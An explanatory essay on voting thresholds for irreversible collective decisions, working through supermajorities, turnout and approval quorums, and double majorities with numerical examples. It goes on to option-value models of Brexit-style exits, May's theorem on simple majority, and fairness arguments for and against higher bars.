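# Supermajority and double-majority thresholds for irreversible collective decisions

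## What counts as a supermajority, a double majority and an irreversible decision?

If 51% of voters pass a law this year, 51% can repeal it next year. But after some decisions, even a much larger majority cannot restore the earlier situation.

In parliaments, clubs and referendums, the side with more than half of the votes usually wins, but constitutions and statutes often set a higher threshold for particular subjects. The question of a higher threshold often comes up with referendums, in which the whole electorate votes directly on one question. Bulmer's *Direct Democracy* (2017), a guide for constitution-writers from the intergovernmental body International IDEA, notes that governments call referendums most often to ratify or amend a constitution or to settle questions of statehood. Mistakes on these subjects can be hard to correct, and the exact rule matters because two rules that both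 sound like "a large majority" can produce opposite results from the same ballot.

### One ballot, six rules

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 eligible voters and 60% of them vote in a referendum. If 336,000 vote yes and 264,000 vote no, the yes voters are 56% of those who voted and 33.6% of the electorate.

Under a **simple majority**, a proposal needs more votes for it than against it, and abstentions do not matter. This proposal passes by 72,000 votes. A **supermajority** is a required share of the votes cast greater than one half. With a 55% threshold, the proposal needs 330,000 yes votes and passes with 6,000 to spare. With a 60% threshold, it needs 360,000 and falls 24,000 short.

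Quorums take non-voters into account. A **turnout quorum** is a minimum share of eligible voters who must vote for the result to count. A 50% turnout quorum requires 500,000 people to vote. Since 600,000 did, the simple majority decides. An **approval quorum** is a minimum share of all eligible voters who must vote yes. A 40% approval quorum requires 400,000 yes votes, so the proposal fails by 64,000.

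Turnout quorums and approval quorums are easy to confuse, even in the literature. Bulmer lists Denmark's rule for constitutional change under "turnout quotas", but it is an approval quorum, because it requires both a majority of the votes cast and the approval of at least 40% of the electorate. *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (Qvortrup and Trueblood, 2023) classes an Italian rule as a supermajority, but that rule requires a simple majority and the participation of more than half of those eligible. The paper's table also gives a different Danish rule, under which a bill falls only if the majority against it amounts to at least 30% of all voters. This reverses an approval quorum by requiring opponents, rather than supporters, to reach the threshold. The table labels it as the rule for constitutional change, but the article cited, article 42 of the Danish constitution,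 deals with ordinary bills.

Opponents can defeat a proposal by staying at home under a turnout quorum, but not under an approval quorum. If 100,001 of the 264,000 no voters in the example stay at home, turnout drops to 499,999 and the proposal fails the 50% turnout quorum, even though its share of the votes cast rises to 67%. Their absence makes no difference to an approval quorum, because there are still 336,000 yes votes. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, treats the two quorums separately. In the Venice Commission's illustration, 48% of electors favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% plan to abstain. If the 5% also stay at home, turnout is 48% and the proposal fails a 50% turnout quorum. With a 40% approval quorum, it would pass whether or not the 5% voted.

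An approval quorum also behaves like a supermajority that slides with turnout. Write *t* for turnout and *y* for the yes share of the votes cast. The yes voters' share of the electorate is then *t* × *y*, and an approval quorum of *a* demands

*y* ≥ *a* / *t*.

With *a* at 40% and turnout at 60%, the proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast. At 80% turnout the quorum requires only half, so it adds almost nothing to a simple majority. Below 40% turnout even a unanimous yes vote fails. The 56% in the example would have been enough if turnout had reached about 71.4%.

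Unlike the rules above, a **double majority** depends on where the votes come from. The proposal must win among all voters and also in a set number of regions, states or groups. Switzerland requires a majority of its cantons as well as of its voters, and Australia requires a majority in at least four of its six states as well as nationally. (The Venice Commission uses the term "multiple majority".) Suppose the example country has ten regions, with 60,000 votes cast in each, and a proposal must win in six. It gets 75% of the vote in four regions, or 180,000 yes votes, and 43.3% in each of the other six, or another 156,000. The proposal has 56% of the national vote but fails because it won only four regions.

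| Rule | What the proposal needs | What it gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More yes than no votes | 336,000 to 264,000 | Passes |
| 55% supermajority | 330,000 yes votes | 336,000 | Passes |
| 60% supermajority | 360,000 yes votes | 336,000 | Fails |
| 50% turnout quorum, with a simple majority | 500,000 voters | 600,000 | Passes |
| 40% approval quorum | 400,000 yes votes | 336,000 | Fails |
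| Double majority | A national majority and six of ten regions | 56% and four regions | Fails |

Lawmakers can combine these rules. Montenegro's 2006 independence vote required turnout above 50% and a yes share of at least 55%, as Qvortrup and Trueblood record. The example ballot would have met both requirements. The words "threshold" and "bar" refer to the whole requirement, however many parts it has. A proposal that misses any part fails, and the status quo (the arrangement already in force) continues.

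### When a decision cannot be undone

"Irreversible" is harder to define than any of the voting rules because, taken literally, it applies to everything. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs one way, so a man who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working has lost that working time forever. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) found in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* that about three-quarters of the 91 articles making substantive use of "irreversible" or "reversible" gave no explicit definition.

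*Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) defines irreversibility relative to the party affected. Three conditions must hold for that party. First, the effects can be expected to last for the party's lifetime or longer. Second, the party has no means of undoing them and cannot acquire any. Third, the change destroys something that the party has reason to regard as irreplaceable, or creates something with no equivalent. A new law can therefore be irreversible for a citizen but not for the government that passed it. The paper's main case is land in Tanzania, where the government gave foreign investors 99-year leases. The smallholders who farmed the land will not outlive such a lease, though the country may well do so.

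An **irreversible decision** is one that later voters cannot undo, or could undo only with great difficulty or expense. Nothing irreplaceable has to be at stake, since a country can get stuck with a choice that destroyed nothing. Physical constraints are only one of the things that can make a decision hard to undo.

**What is lost cannot be restored.** If a parliament floods a valley to make a reservoir, a later parliament can drain it, but that will not bring back the old woodland or the village. Sunstein takes a similar case from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 imagined a choice between keeping a virgin redwood forest for recreation and opening it to clear-cut logging. People can replant the cleared land, but they cannot restore an ancient forest on any timescale that matters to the voters. Buhr and colleagues would call this irreversibility "relative" because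 it depends on human timescales. They reserve "categorical" for cases such as extinction, which no amount of time can reverse.

**Undoing the decision needs the consent of others.** Leaving the European Union is a clear case. Article 50 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* lets any member state decide to withdraw under its own constitutional rules. Its membership ends two years after it gives notice, unless a withdrawal agreement or a unanimous extension sets another date. To rejoin, it must apply under Article 49 like any other candidate. The Council, which represents the member governments, must agree unanimously, the European Parliament must consent by a majority of all its members, and every member state must ratify the terms of accession.

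The United Kingdom, which voted to leave in 2016, now faces this asymmetry. Polls in the summer of 2026 put support for returning at around 60%, excluding "don't knows", according to European Movement UK's *Targeting 2036* (2026). That organisation campaigns for rejoining, and even its target date is 2036, twenty years after the vote. Duff (2026), in *Options for Britain*, expects no strategic decision from the British government until after the next election. A British majority of any size can only produce an application, which governments and parliaments elsewhere would have to approve, even though no physical obstacle or British law prevents a return.

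**The law forbids or hinders repeal.** Lawyers use **entrenchment** to mean making a rule harder to repeal than ordinary law. On 3 November 2026 North Dakotans voted on a proposal to raise the threshold for amending their state constitution from a simple majority to 60%. The proposal was itself a constitutional amendment, so it needed only a simple majority to pass, but repealing it afterwards would take 60%. The 56% majority in the example above could have passed the rule but not repealed it. Some constitutions forbid any amendment of certain clauses.

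No vote can remove a physical obstacle. Other parties whose consent is needed may give it if they change their minds or get something in return. An entrenched rule lasts only as long as people respect the constitution that contains it, and a sufficiently large majority can often repeal it by the prescribed route. Reversing a decision can involve several of these obstacles at once. For example, a province that secedes needs its former country's agreement to reunite, and by then it may have written a constitution that makes reunion harder to approve.

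### Degrees, and the cost of doing nothing

Sunstein doubts that any clear line separates the reversible from the irreversible. He suggests a continuum based on how hard it would be to go back. Bulmer describes a Swedish referendum whose result was easy to reverse. Voters rejected a switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1955, and parliament passed a law to make the switch anyway in 1963, without another referendum. Leaving the European Union is much harder to reverse, because readmission takes years of negotiation and any member can block it. Losing the redwoods would be harder still to reverse, and the extinction of a species is at the far end of the continuum.

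A decision's reversibility is separate from its importance. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein remarks, but people take no special precautions to keep their wisdom teeth. An irreversible change can also be an improvement, and Pols and Romijn give education as an example. Conversely, a tax law that the next parliament can easily repeal may ruin many people before it is repealed.

When a proposal fails, its supporters can often try again, even though approval may be final. Scotland voted on a devolved legislature in 1979 and again in 1997, when the proposal passed. Palau, in the Pacific, held seven unsuccessful votes on an agreement with the United States between 1983 and 1990, then approved it in 1993 under easier rules.

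That holds only if the status quo is stable. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a decision to put off cutting emissions has effects that later voters cannot reverse. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered either, and Sunstein concludes that people who worry about irreversibility often face it on both sides of the choice. Pols and Romijn give the example of the last tigers on earth, which are about to kill the last antelopes. Someone who can save the antelopes only by shooting the tigers will see a species disappear whatever he does, so irreversibility alone gives him no reason to prefer either course. Pols and Romijn therefore want to reserve the concept for clear departures from a stable status quo.

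On a ballot, then, either a yes or a no can be the irreversible outcome. Suppose existing law protects the redwood forest, and the proposal is to allow logging. A yes is final, while a no leaves the matter open for another year. Now suppose the loggers already hold permits, and the proposal is to stop them. The trees are cut down if the proposal fails, and raising the threshold makes that more likely, as opponents of high thresholds point out.

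## Why would irreversibility call for more than half the votes?

If a yes is final and a no leaves the matter open, a no lets the voters choose later, when they may know more or want something else. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open **option value**. Arrow and Fisher brought the idea into environmental economics with their redwood forest example. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a closely related idea central to the theory of business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

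### One owner and one forest

Suppose one person owns the forest and can log it this year or decide again next year. Logging now brings in $10,000 this year. In later years, the cleared land will be worth either $60,000 more than the standing forest or $50,000 less, with equal probability, and the owner will find out which by next year. The later effect averages a gain of $5,000, so logging now has an expected value of $15,000, and an owner who had to choose now or never would log.

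An owner who waits gives up this year's $10,000 but can choose to log only if the news is good. Waiting therefore gives a half chance of $60,000, which is worth $30,000, twice the value of logging now. It also avoids a half chance of losing $50,000. Avoiding that risk is worth $25,000, which is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. If the trees could grow back overnight, any gain this year would justify logging this year. Because they can't, this year's gain has to exceed $25,000.

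Dixit and Pindyck use a slightly different measure, the value that the right to postpone adds to a now-or-never choice. Here that is $15,000, because the choice is worth $30,000 with the right to postpone and $15,000 without it. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) shows that the two values can be equal but differ in the cases of practical interest. On either measure, the owner should wait.

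The example assumes that the owner can learn what cleared land is worth while the forest still stands. If the only way to learn this were to clear the forest, waiting a year would cost $10,000 and bring no benefit.

### An electorate that changes its mind

Voters, unlike the owner, disagree with one another, and today's majority may be a minority by the next vote. With this in mind, the economist Kenneth Rogoff (2024) argued in *Britain's Democratic Failure*, eight years after the Brexit referendum, that radical change should require a clear mandate that can at least survive the normal swings in election results. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, used a similar idea to build a model for calculating a threshold.

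In each period of Moldovanu and Rosar's model, a large electorate votes to "remain" or "leave". If the country remains, it votes again in the next period, but leaving ends the voting for good. Every voter receives ½ in each period in which the country remains. After it leaves, a voter receives 1 in each period when circumstances make them a winner from leaving, and 0 otherwise. The share of winners, *p*, changes with events such as a recession or a refugee crisis. The model draws *p* at random each period, independently of the past, and then draws which voters are the winners. Voters therefore know only whether they would gain from leaving in the current period, not in later ones.

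A discount factor, δ, is the weight of the next period relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit in the next period counts for 90% of the same benefit now, and a benefit two periods away counts for 81%.

Moldovanu and Rosar judge decisions by the average payoff across all voters, which is *p* in a period outside and ½ in a period inside. If the country could leave and rejoin freely, it should be out whenever *p* is above ½ and in whenever it is below. A simple majority produces this result if winners vote to leave and losers vote to remain.

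Now make leaving final. The gain this period is still *p* − ½, but the country also gives up its later choices. Let Δ be the value today of entering the next period with the choice still open, compared with having already left. The country should leave only if *p* − ½ is at least Δ, so the best cutoff is

*p*\* = ½ + Δ.

To find Δ, compare the two countries one period later. The country that remained can still leave, in which case it does exactly as well as the country that has already gone. If remaining is better, it gains ½ − *p* in that period and keeps its choice for the period after, which is worth another Δ. Its advantage is therefore the larger of zero and Δ + ½ − *p*. Averaging over the possible values of *p* (written E) and discounting by one period gives

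Δ = δ E[max(0, Δ + ½ − *p*)].

The solution is always positive, so the best cutoff is always above one half. This result doesn't require assuming that tradition deserves special respect or that voters make mistakes.

A specific number requires an assumption about how *p* varies. Suppose every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a cutoff of *p*\*, the average of max(0, *p*\* − *p*) is then *p*\*²/2. The equation becomes *p*\* − ½ = δ*p*\*²/2, and its solution is

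*p*\* = (1 − √(1 − δ)) / δ.

The figures below are a calculation from Moldovanu and Rosar's equation, since their paper does not work this case.

| Weight of the next period (δ) | Best cutoff (*p*\*) | Average number of votes until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 66.7% | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 76.0% | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 90.9% | 11.0 |

The second row is easy to check. With a cutoff of two-thirds, *p* falls below the cutoff two times in three, and by one-third on average when it does. The average shortfall over all cases is therefore 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Multiplying that by 0.75 gives 1/6, the difference between two-thirds and one half.

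Voters take option value into account under a simple majority, but it is too small to change their votes. A current winner gains ½ by leaving today, while the option value at δ = 0.75 is 1/6. Every current winner therefore still votes to leave, and the yes vote equals the share of winners. If that share is 55%, the average gain from leaving today is 0.05, far less than the 1/6 that the country gives up. The proposal would still pass under a simple majority, but it would fail under a two-thirds threshold.

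The cutoff is sensitive to δ, which depends on both people's patience and the time between votes. If people discount the future by 3% a year and vote once a decade, δ is about 0.74 and the formula yields a cutoff of 66%. If they vote every year, δ is 0.97 and the cutoff rises to 85%. The 85% figure assumes that the share of winners starts afresh every year, but on most questions it changes much more slowly. The model therefore supports a threshold above one half better than it supports any particular percentage.

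### When no majority is large enough

Under some conditions the best cutoff exceeds 100%, which means the country should never leave. If the average share of winners over time, *p̄*, is 40%, then leaving gains only ½ per voter in the first period, even when everyone is a winner. In each later period outside, voters lose 0.1 on average, because they get 0.4 instead of 0.5. The discounted weight of all the later periods together is δ/(1 − δ). When δ is above 0.833, this weight exceeds 5, and the later losses outweigh the largest possible gain in the first period.

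The general condition is that average support is below one half and

δ > 1 / (2(1 − *p̄*)).

The critical value is 0.909 when average support is 45%, and 0.714 when it is 30%. If average support is one half or more, there is always some majority large enough to justify leaving.

The right threshold therefore depends on what the two campaigns are arguing about. People who think leaving would benefit most voters most of the time will calculate a lower threshold than people who think the opposite, and no one can observe the average level of support in advance. Moldovanu and Rosar consider a constitution-writer who must choose the rule before knowing how support will vary. They conclude that some supermajority is still best, though its size depends on which patterns of support the constitution-writer thinks likely.

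### Why voters may rush

Moldovanu and Rosar show that a country may vote to leave even when nearly all its voters would rather remain for good, because voting to leave can be sensible for anyone who expects the country to leave soon anyway.

A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose the share of winners is 55% in half of all periods and 25% in the other half, averaging 40%, and δ is 0.95. Under these assumptions, the country should never leave. Now take a current winner who would gain ½ if the country left today.

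If this voter trusts the others never to leave, staying is worth 0.1 in every future period, or a total of 1.9 after discounting. That is more than ½, so the winner votes to remain. All the others reason the same way, so the country stays.

If the voter instead expects everyone to follow their immediate interest, the country will leave the next time 55% are winners. Staying today then only postpones the exit, by one further period on average. The advantage of staying solves Δ = 0.95 × ½ × (0.25 + Δ), which gives Δ ≈ 0.23. This is less than ½, so the winner votes to leave. The other winners do the same, as they all expected. The country leaves the first time 55% are winners, although even those who voted to leave would have preferred a guarantee of remaining forever.

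Patience does not cure this. At δ = 0.99 a permanent stay would be worth 9.9 to each voter, but a stay that everyone expects to end soon is worth only about 0.25. (In some other patterns of support, sufficiently patient voters do avoid the rush under a simple majority.)

A higher threshold works by making an early exit seem unlikely. In the example, any threshold above 55% removes the rush, because the winners alone can never meet it. A more spread-out distribution needs a higher threshold. Moldovanu and Rosar plot one with average support of about 43% and δ at 0.9, for which solving their equations gives a threshold of roughly 78.5%. A smaller supermajority would still help by delaying the exit.

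Moldovanu and Rosar also find that setting the threshold too low can harm voters far more than setting it too high. If one unit is the difference between winning and losing for one period, each voter in the example loses about 1.8 units from the rush under a simple majority at δ = 0.95 and 9.8 units at δ = 0.99, and the loss grows without limit as δ approaches 1. But when average support for leaving is above one half, the loss from too high a threshold approaches a limit below one unit as voters become very patient.

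The difference arises because voters can break a deadlock but cannot undo an exit. Suppose average support is 60% and the current winners alone cannot meet the threshold. Current losers would give up ½ by leaving today, but if they expected the deadlock to last forever, they would gain 1.9 from leaving in later periods. Some of them therefore vote to leave, which limits the delay. This part of the result depends on a demanding assumption, that some losers will vote against their immediate interest. If none ever did, everyone would lose 0.1 in each period of deadlock, and the total loss would also grow without limit.

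The difference between setting the threshold too low and too high is not always large. In the evenly spread case, with δ at 0.9, the best cutoff is 76%. A simple majority leaves each voter about 0.06 of a unit worse off and a 90% requirement about 0.05, so both losses are small. The warning about low thresholds applies most strongly when leaving would be a mistake in the long run and voters do not trust one another to reject it.

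### Voting twice, or letting either side win for good

Whoever sets the threshold must know how high it has to be to stop a rush. Moldovanu and Rosar examined two other mechanisms that require less knowledge.

One safeguard is to require a proposal to win two votes in a row. Moldovanu and Rosar (2019) found in an earlier working paper, *Brexit*, that this rule avoids the rush to leave without a precisely chosen threshold, though it can cause inefficient delay. The model's logic suggests that the rule works because the country does not leave after the first yes vote. People who would gain from leaving now get no immediate benefit from that vote, and nobody knows who would gain next time, so people can judge the proposal by its long-run effect and reject it at the first vote if that effect is bad. The drawback is that the country must wait another period even when leaving is plainly right.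 The protection also weakens if people who would gain now expect to gain at the second vote too.

Holding two votes has a more practical advantage when the terms of a change are unknown at the start. *Voting once or voting twice*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, argues that a double referendum written into the 2016 legislation would have pressed the British government to negotiate realistically, because voters could have rejected a poor agreement and stayed in the European Union. The second vote would then have supplied new information, which option value depends on.

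The other mechanism lets either side win permanently, but only by a wide margin. Moldovanu and Rosar illustrate it with a remark by Nigel Farage, then leader of the UK Independence Party, who told the *Mirror* in May 2016 that a 52–48 result "would be unfinished business by a long way", but that a two-thirds vote to remain would end the matter. If the rule required two-thirds, a yes vote that large would mean leaving, a no vote that large would mean remaining forever, and any result in between would lead to another vote.

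In the example with 55% and 25% winners, this changes what a current winner can expect from staying. In half of all periods most people are losers, and "remain" can then win for good. At δ = 0.95 that chance alone makes staying worth at least 0.95, compared with ½ for leaving, so current winners no longer have a reason to rush to leave. If leaving is always a mistake and voters are patient enough, the result holds for any margin between one half and unanimity. When "remain" is ahead, even the current winners prefer to make it permanent, because they would rather stay forever than risk a bad exit later. Moldovanu and Rosar add that the result also holds if leaving needs only a simple majority, as long as a large enough vote to remain is permanent.

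When leaving is sometimes the right decision, the two-sided rule has no such advantage. The majority required for leaving must then be set correctly, at the same *p*\* as before. A decision to remain is also hard to make permanent. Moldovanu and Rosar concede that the rule needs a way to commit the country to remaining, and ordinary legislation cannot provide one if a later parliament can call another referendum.

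### When a simple majority is still best

The argument depends on people's fortunes changing over time. If each voter is permanently a winner or a loser, a 55% share of winners today will still be 55% in every later period, and waiting has no value. Moldovanu and Rosar confirm that a simple majority is then best even though leaving is irreversible. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, reach the same conclusion in a different model. They give the example of job quotas for an ethnic group or for women, where people who would benefit from a quota today will probably benefit from it tomorrow.

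Even when voters' preferences are fixed, requiring a larger lead can be justified while some people have not yet voted. Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, study votes that arrive over several weeks and ask when the count so far is good enough evidence of what the whole electorate wants. The lead they require depends on turnout and falls to zero at the deadline. In a test on past referendums from Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on its spending, a rule that tolerated a 2% chance of error would have decided the median referendum on day 11 of 28. Their supermajority corrects for missing votes, so it does not justify overruling a majority once everyone has had the chance to vote.

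In most real decisions, people's present gains partly predict their future gains. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold falls towards one half as this prediction improves, but reaches one half only when the prediction is perfect. Moldovanu and Rosar point to an opposing effect. People who gain from leaving are more eager to leave if they expect to keep gaining, and under a simple majority this can turn a possible rush to leave into an unavoidable one.

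The case for a supermajority depends just as much on how polarised voters are. In the basic model everyone is either a full winner or a full loser, so at 55% support the middle voter gains ½ from leaving while the average gain is only 0.05. The threshold has to correct for that gap. Moldovanu and Rosar then add moderate voters, whose gains and losses are smaller. If only 20% of the electorate is polarised and the moderates cluster around indifference, the middle voter is less eager to leave than the average gain would justify, and a simple majority is best. At 40%, whether the middle voter is too eager depends on how many winners there are. At 50% or more the middle voter is always too eager, which again justifies a supermajority. If the moderates' payoffs are spread evenly instead of clustered, a supermajority is justified at every level of polarisation. The case for a high threshold is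 therefore much weaker when most people have mild views on an irreversible proposal than when the proposal splits the country into two camps.

### The opposite bias

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik argued in 1991 that majorities are too reluctant to adopt reforms. Suppose 40 of 100 voters know they would each gain 1 from a reform. Of the other 60, 20 would gain 1 and 40 would lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 expects to lose 1/3, so the reform fails by 60 to 40. If it had passed, 60 people would have ended up supporting it.

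If voters adopt a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, they repeal it. But they can permanently reject a reform that would have helped most of them. This biases decisions towards the status quo, and a supermajority requirement would make that bias worse.

Moldovanu and Rosar trace the disagreement to two of Fernandez and Rodrik's assumptions, that reforms can be repealed and that people learn how a reform affects them only by adopting it. If reforms can't be repealed, bad ones last as well as good ones. If people can also learn more while they wait, rejecting a proposal has an option value, because they can still adopt it later when they know more. Self-interested voters underrate that value, which biases the vote against the status quo instead of toward it.

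Waiting is less valuable when people can learn the effects of an irreversible change only by making it. The only remaining option value comes from changes in circumstances. Messner and Polborn discuss a country considering whether to join the euro, which is hard to leave. Its voters can learn something from outside, for instance by watching people like themselves in countries that have already joined, but voters in the first country to try something cannot learn this way.

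### When the option to wait does harm

Having the option to wait can never hurt a single owner, who can always ignore it, but it can hurt a group. In 1993, Hans Gersbach gave an example in which three voters deciding by simple majority all expect to do worse when they can postpone a decision, because a later majority may use the option against them.

Messner and Polborn extended this to groups of any size and looked for the best voting rule. Their voters can adopt a project now, in which case it lasts for two periods, or vote again in the second and final period. In each period a person has an even chance of receiving 1 from the project, and everyone pays a cost, *c*, between 0 and 1. Winners gain 1 − *c* and losers lose *c*, so the stakes can be unequal, whereas Moldovanu and Rosar made them equal. At the first vote, people know whether they would win or lose in the first period but not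 in the second.

Suppose a large electorate votes by simple majority on a bad project with a cost of 0.8. A current winner gains 0.2 if it passes now and expects to lose 0.3 in the second period, a total of −0.1. If the project is rejected, it has about an even chance of passing next time, when this voter may be on the losing side, so the expected value of rejection is −0.15. The voter therefore supports the project despite expecting a net loss, because the expected loss from rejecting it is larger.

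A good project, with a cost of 0.2, leads to the opposite error. A current loser would lose 0.2 now and expects to gain 0.3 later, so adopting the project now is worth 0.1 to them. Waiting is worth 0.15, because the project may well pass next time and they lose nothing today, so they vote no.

A two-thirds threshold corrects both votes. In a large electorate where about half the people are winners in any period, a rejected project has almost no chance of passing later. Waiting is then worth about zero, so the current winner rejects the bad project and the current loser accepts the good one. A higher threshold can thus speed up the adoption of good projects. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) describes another way that requiring agreement can speed up a decision. In the committee it studies, both factions must support a project, and they may approve it early, before news of who wins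 and who loses makes agreement impossible. Approving early is less desirable when the decision cannot be undone.

Messner and Polborn calculate that if costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold lies between 7/11 (63.6%) and two-thirds. A simple majority would be best if there were no option to wait, but with that option it is the worst of all thresholds from one half up to unanimity.

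Irreversibility is only part of the reason for requiring a supermajority. Messner and Polborn also consider the case where voters can cancel an adopted project with the same majority needed to adopt it. Even with a 50% chance that cancelling is possible at no cost, the best threshold stays between 63.6% and 75%. Moldovanu and Rosar, however, find that a simple majority is best for fully reversible decisions. The results differ because of the size of voters' gains and losses. A simple majority rule counts the winners but ignores how much they gain, while a high threshold tends to let through only low-cost projects that even current losers accept. Unequal gains and losses are therefore a reason for a supermajority whether or not the decision is final.

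In this model, the option to wait is not worth having even under the best single threshold. With more than five voters and evenly spread costs, people expect to do better if they must decide once and for all by simple majority. Messner and Polborn find that changing the threshold between votes can solve this problem. The group does better than with a single final vote if the first vote needs little or no more than a simple majority and the second needs at least 63.6%. The higher second threshold makes a "no" in the first vote more likely to last, much as Farage's two-thirds would have done. Messner and Polborn doubt that many constitutions could apply such a rule, because supporters of a defeated proposal could reword it and present it as a new one.

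## Is a higher bar unfair to the majority?

If 59% of voters support a proposal that needs 60%, the other 41% get what they want. Option value may justify that outcome because it benefits the average voter over time, but the 59% can still complain that the rule is unfair to them. A 1952 theorem about simple majorities gives their complaint a formal basis.

### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, studied rules for choosing between two options. Each voter supports one option, supports the other or is indifferent, and the rule turns those positions into a win for one option or a tie. May set four conditions:

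- The rule is decisive: every possible set of votes produces exactly one result.
- It treats voters equally: if any two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- It is neutral between the options: if every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too.
- It is responsive: if an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

May proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Hansen (2009) sets out the proof in the lecture slides *Kenneth O. May*. Because voters are equal, only the number on each side matters. Suppose 40 people support each option, and then they all change sides. The numbers stay the same, so the result must too, but neutrality requires any win to pass to the other option. The result must therefore be a tie. Under responsiveness, one extra supporter breaks the tie and further supporters cannot undo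 the win, so the option with more votes always wins.

A supermajority rule breaks only one of May's conditions, neutrality. With a 60% threshold, a proposal with 56% support fails. If every voter switched sides, it would have 44% support and fail again, whereas neutrality requires the result to reverse. But any two voters can exchange ballots without affecting the result, so the rule still treats voters equally in May's sense. Hansen finds that a two-thirds rule also fails only neutrality.

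A double majority also treats voters unequally. A proposal that fails because its supporters are concentrated in too few regions could pass if some of them swapped ballots with opponents elsewhere.

### Why neutrality matters

Under a 60% threshold, it takes three yes votes to balance two no votes. The rule is the same whoever casts them, but people who want change know that their votes carry less weight. Weale's *Three Types of Majority Rule* (2019) treats majority rule as an expression of democratic fairness. Qvortrup and Trueblood report his view that political equality requires deciding only by the numbers on each side, with no bias towards the status quo. Waldron's *Five to Four* (2014), an article about voting among judges, calls fairness the most powerful argument for majority decision in democratic theory. Majority rule is fair to the supporters of each option because it is neutral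 between the options.

A supermajority rule most benefits people whom the status quo already favours. Przeworski (2009) argues in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations* that the minority with most to fear from simple majorities is property owners, not women or racial minorities. He cites the political scientist Anthony McGann's *The Logic of Democracy* (2006) for evidence that countries with a single legislative chamber and no outside veto are no more likely to violate rights than other countries, and offers Sweden as an example.

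A high threshold protects a minority only if the minority prefers the status quo. If an existing law harms 20% of the population, they need slightly more than another 30% to join them to repeal it by simple majority, and another 40% under a 60% threshold. People who did not know how the status quo would treat them, and who most feared getting stuck with a bad outcome, would therefore have reason to choose a simple majority. That reasoning assumes they could also undo a bad change, which is false for irreversible changes.

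The theorem shows what a supermajority rule gives up, but not that giving it up is always wrong. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that a departure from neutrality only needs a justification. Its example is people who know they tend to overeat and so make it harder for themselves to decide to eat. Przeworski lists three possible grounds for a departure: some options may be rights, some may be known to be correct, and some mistakes may be worse than others. Nebraska's supreme court needs five of its seven judges to strike down a statute, and even Waldron calls the presumption behind that rule "by no means a silly position".

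Irreversibility belongs under the third of Przeworski's grounds. It also weakens a second fairness argument that Waldron gives for majority decision, that people who lose this time may win next time. Alexis de Tocqueville saw this as a reason for Americans to obey laws they had opposed. If 51% vote to log an ancient forest, the other 49% can't undo the loss by winning a later vote. If 59% vote to log it and fall short of a 60% threshold, they can campaign for another percentage point and try again, so the threshold only delays them as long as the forest remains available.

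### Rousseau's two rules

Jean-Jacques Rousseau defended higher thresholds in *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He thought that only a society's founding agreement needed unanimous consent, and that after that the majority binds everyone else. But he also thought that the more serious the question, the closer the winning opinion should come to unanimity.

Rousseau's maxim bases the required majority on how grave a decision is, so it would demand a large majority even for a grave decision that is easy to reverse. He paired it with a second maxim, that the required lead should shrink as the matter becomes more urgent. When people must decide at once, a majority of one should be enough. Rousseau wanted to combine the two rules, so his chapter supports a lower threshold for some grave decisions as well as a higher one for others.

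### Do losers need a supermajority or broad support?

Qvortrup and Trueblood apply a similar idea to binding referendums on constitutional questions. At the next election, voters can remove a government that breaks its promises, but the next referendum has no fixed date. An election may also produce a coalition, or a parliament whose chambers have different majorities, so that opponents have to work together, whereas a referendum gives one side everything. Its result may also bind people who were too young to vote or not yet born. They conclude that such a decision needs the widest possible public support, which would give even the losers a reason to accept it.

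Some of these problems can be addressed without a higher bar. Qvortrup and Trueblood call referendums irreversible because they usually settle a question for the medium to long term. If the only obstacle to reconsidering is that nobody has to call another vote, the law can set a date for one. The Venice Commission recommends that voters be able to petition for a new referendum on a text they adopted by petition, if necessary after a reasonable interval. Neither remedy would help once loggers had cleared a forest.

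A referendum is still all-or-nothing under a supermajority rule. A 60% threshold reduces the largest possible losing minority from just under 50% to 40%, but that 40% still loses everything. The threshold helps before the vote, by giving the people drafting the proposal more reason to compromise. Trueblood (2024), in *Referendums as Representative Democracy*, suggests another way to soften the result, which is to treat referendums, even on the most fundamental questions, as a means for voters to give direction to their representatives. If representatives still have to work out the terms, a yes vote need not settle everything.

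An irreversible decision binds future voters just as firmly when 90% of today's electorate approves it as when 51% does. If only a yes vote is final, a high threshold leaves more decisions open to future voters, and a large majority is less likely than a narrow one to disappear when opinion shifts. But the threshold itself also binds future voters if most of them want to change an arrangement they inherited.

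Qvortrup and Trueblood also argue that equality means more than giving every ballot the same weight. In their example, 49% of a country speaks one language and 51% another, and the 51% adopt a constitution that abolishes the smaller group's language rights. Everyone has one vote, but the result lowers the standing of almost half the citizens. A 60% threshold would block this constitution. But if the smaller group were only 30% of the population, the other 70% could still pass it. Entrenched rights, or a rule requiring both groups' consent, would protect the minority whatever its size. Qvortrup and Trueblood also accept that a supermajority requirement is indefensible if it prevents a language group from gaining equal rights.

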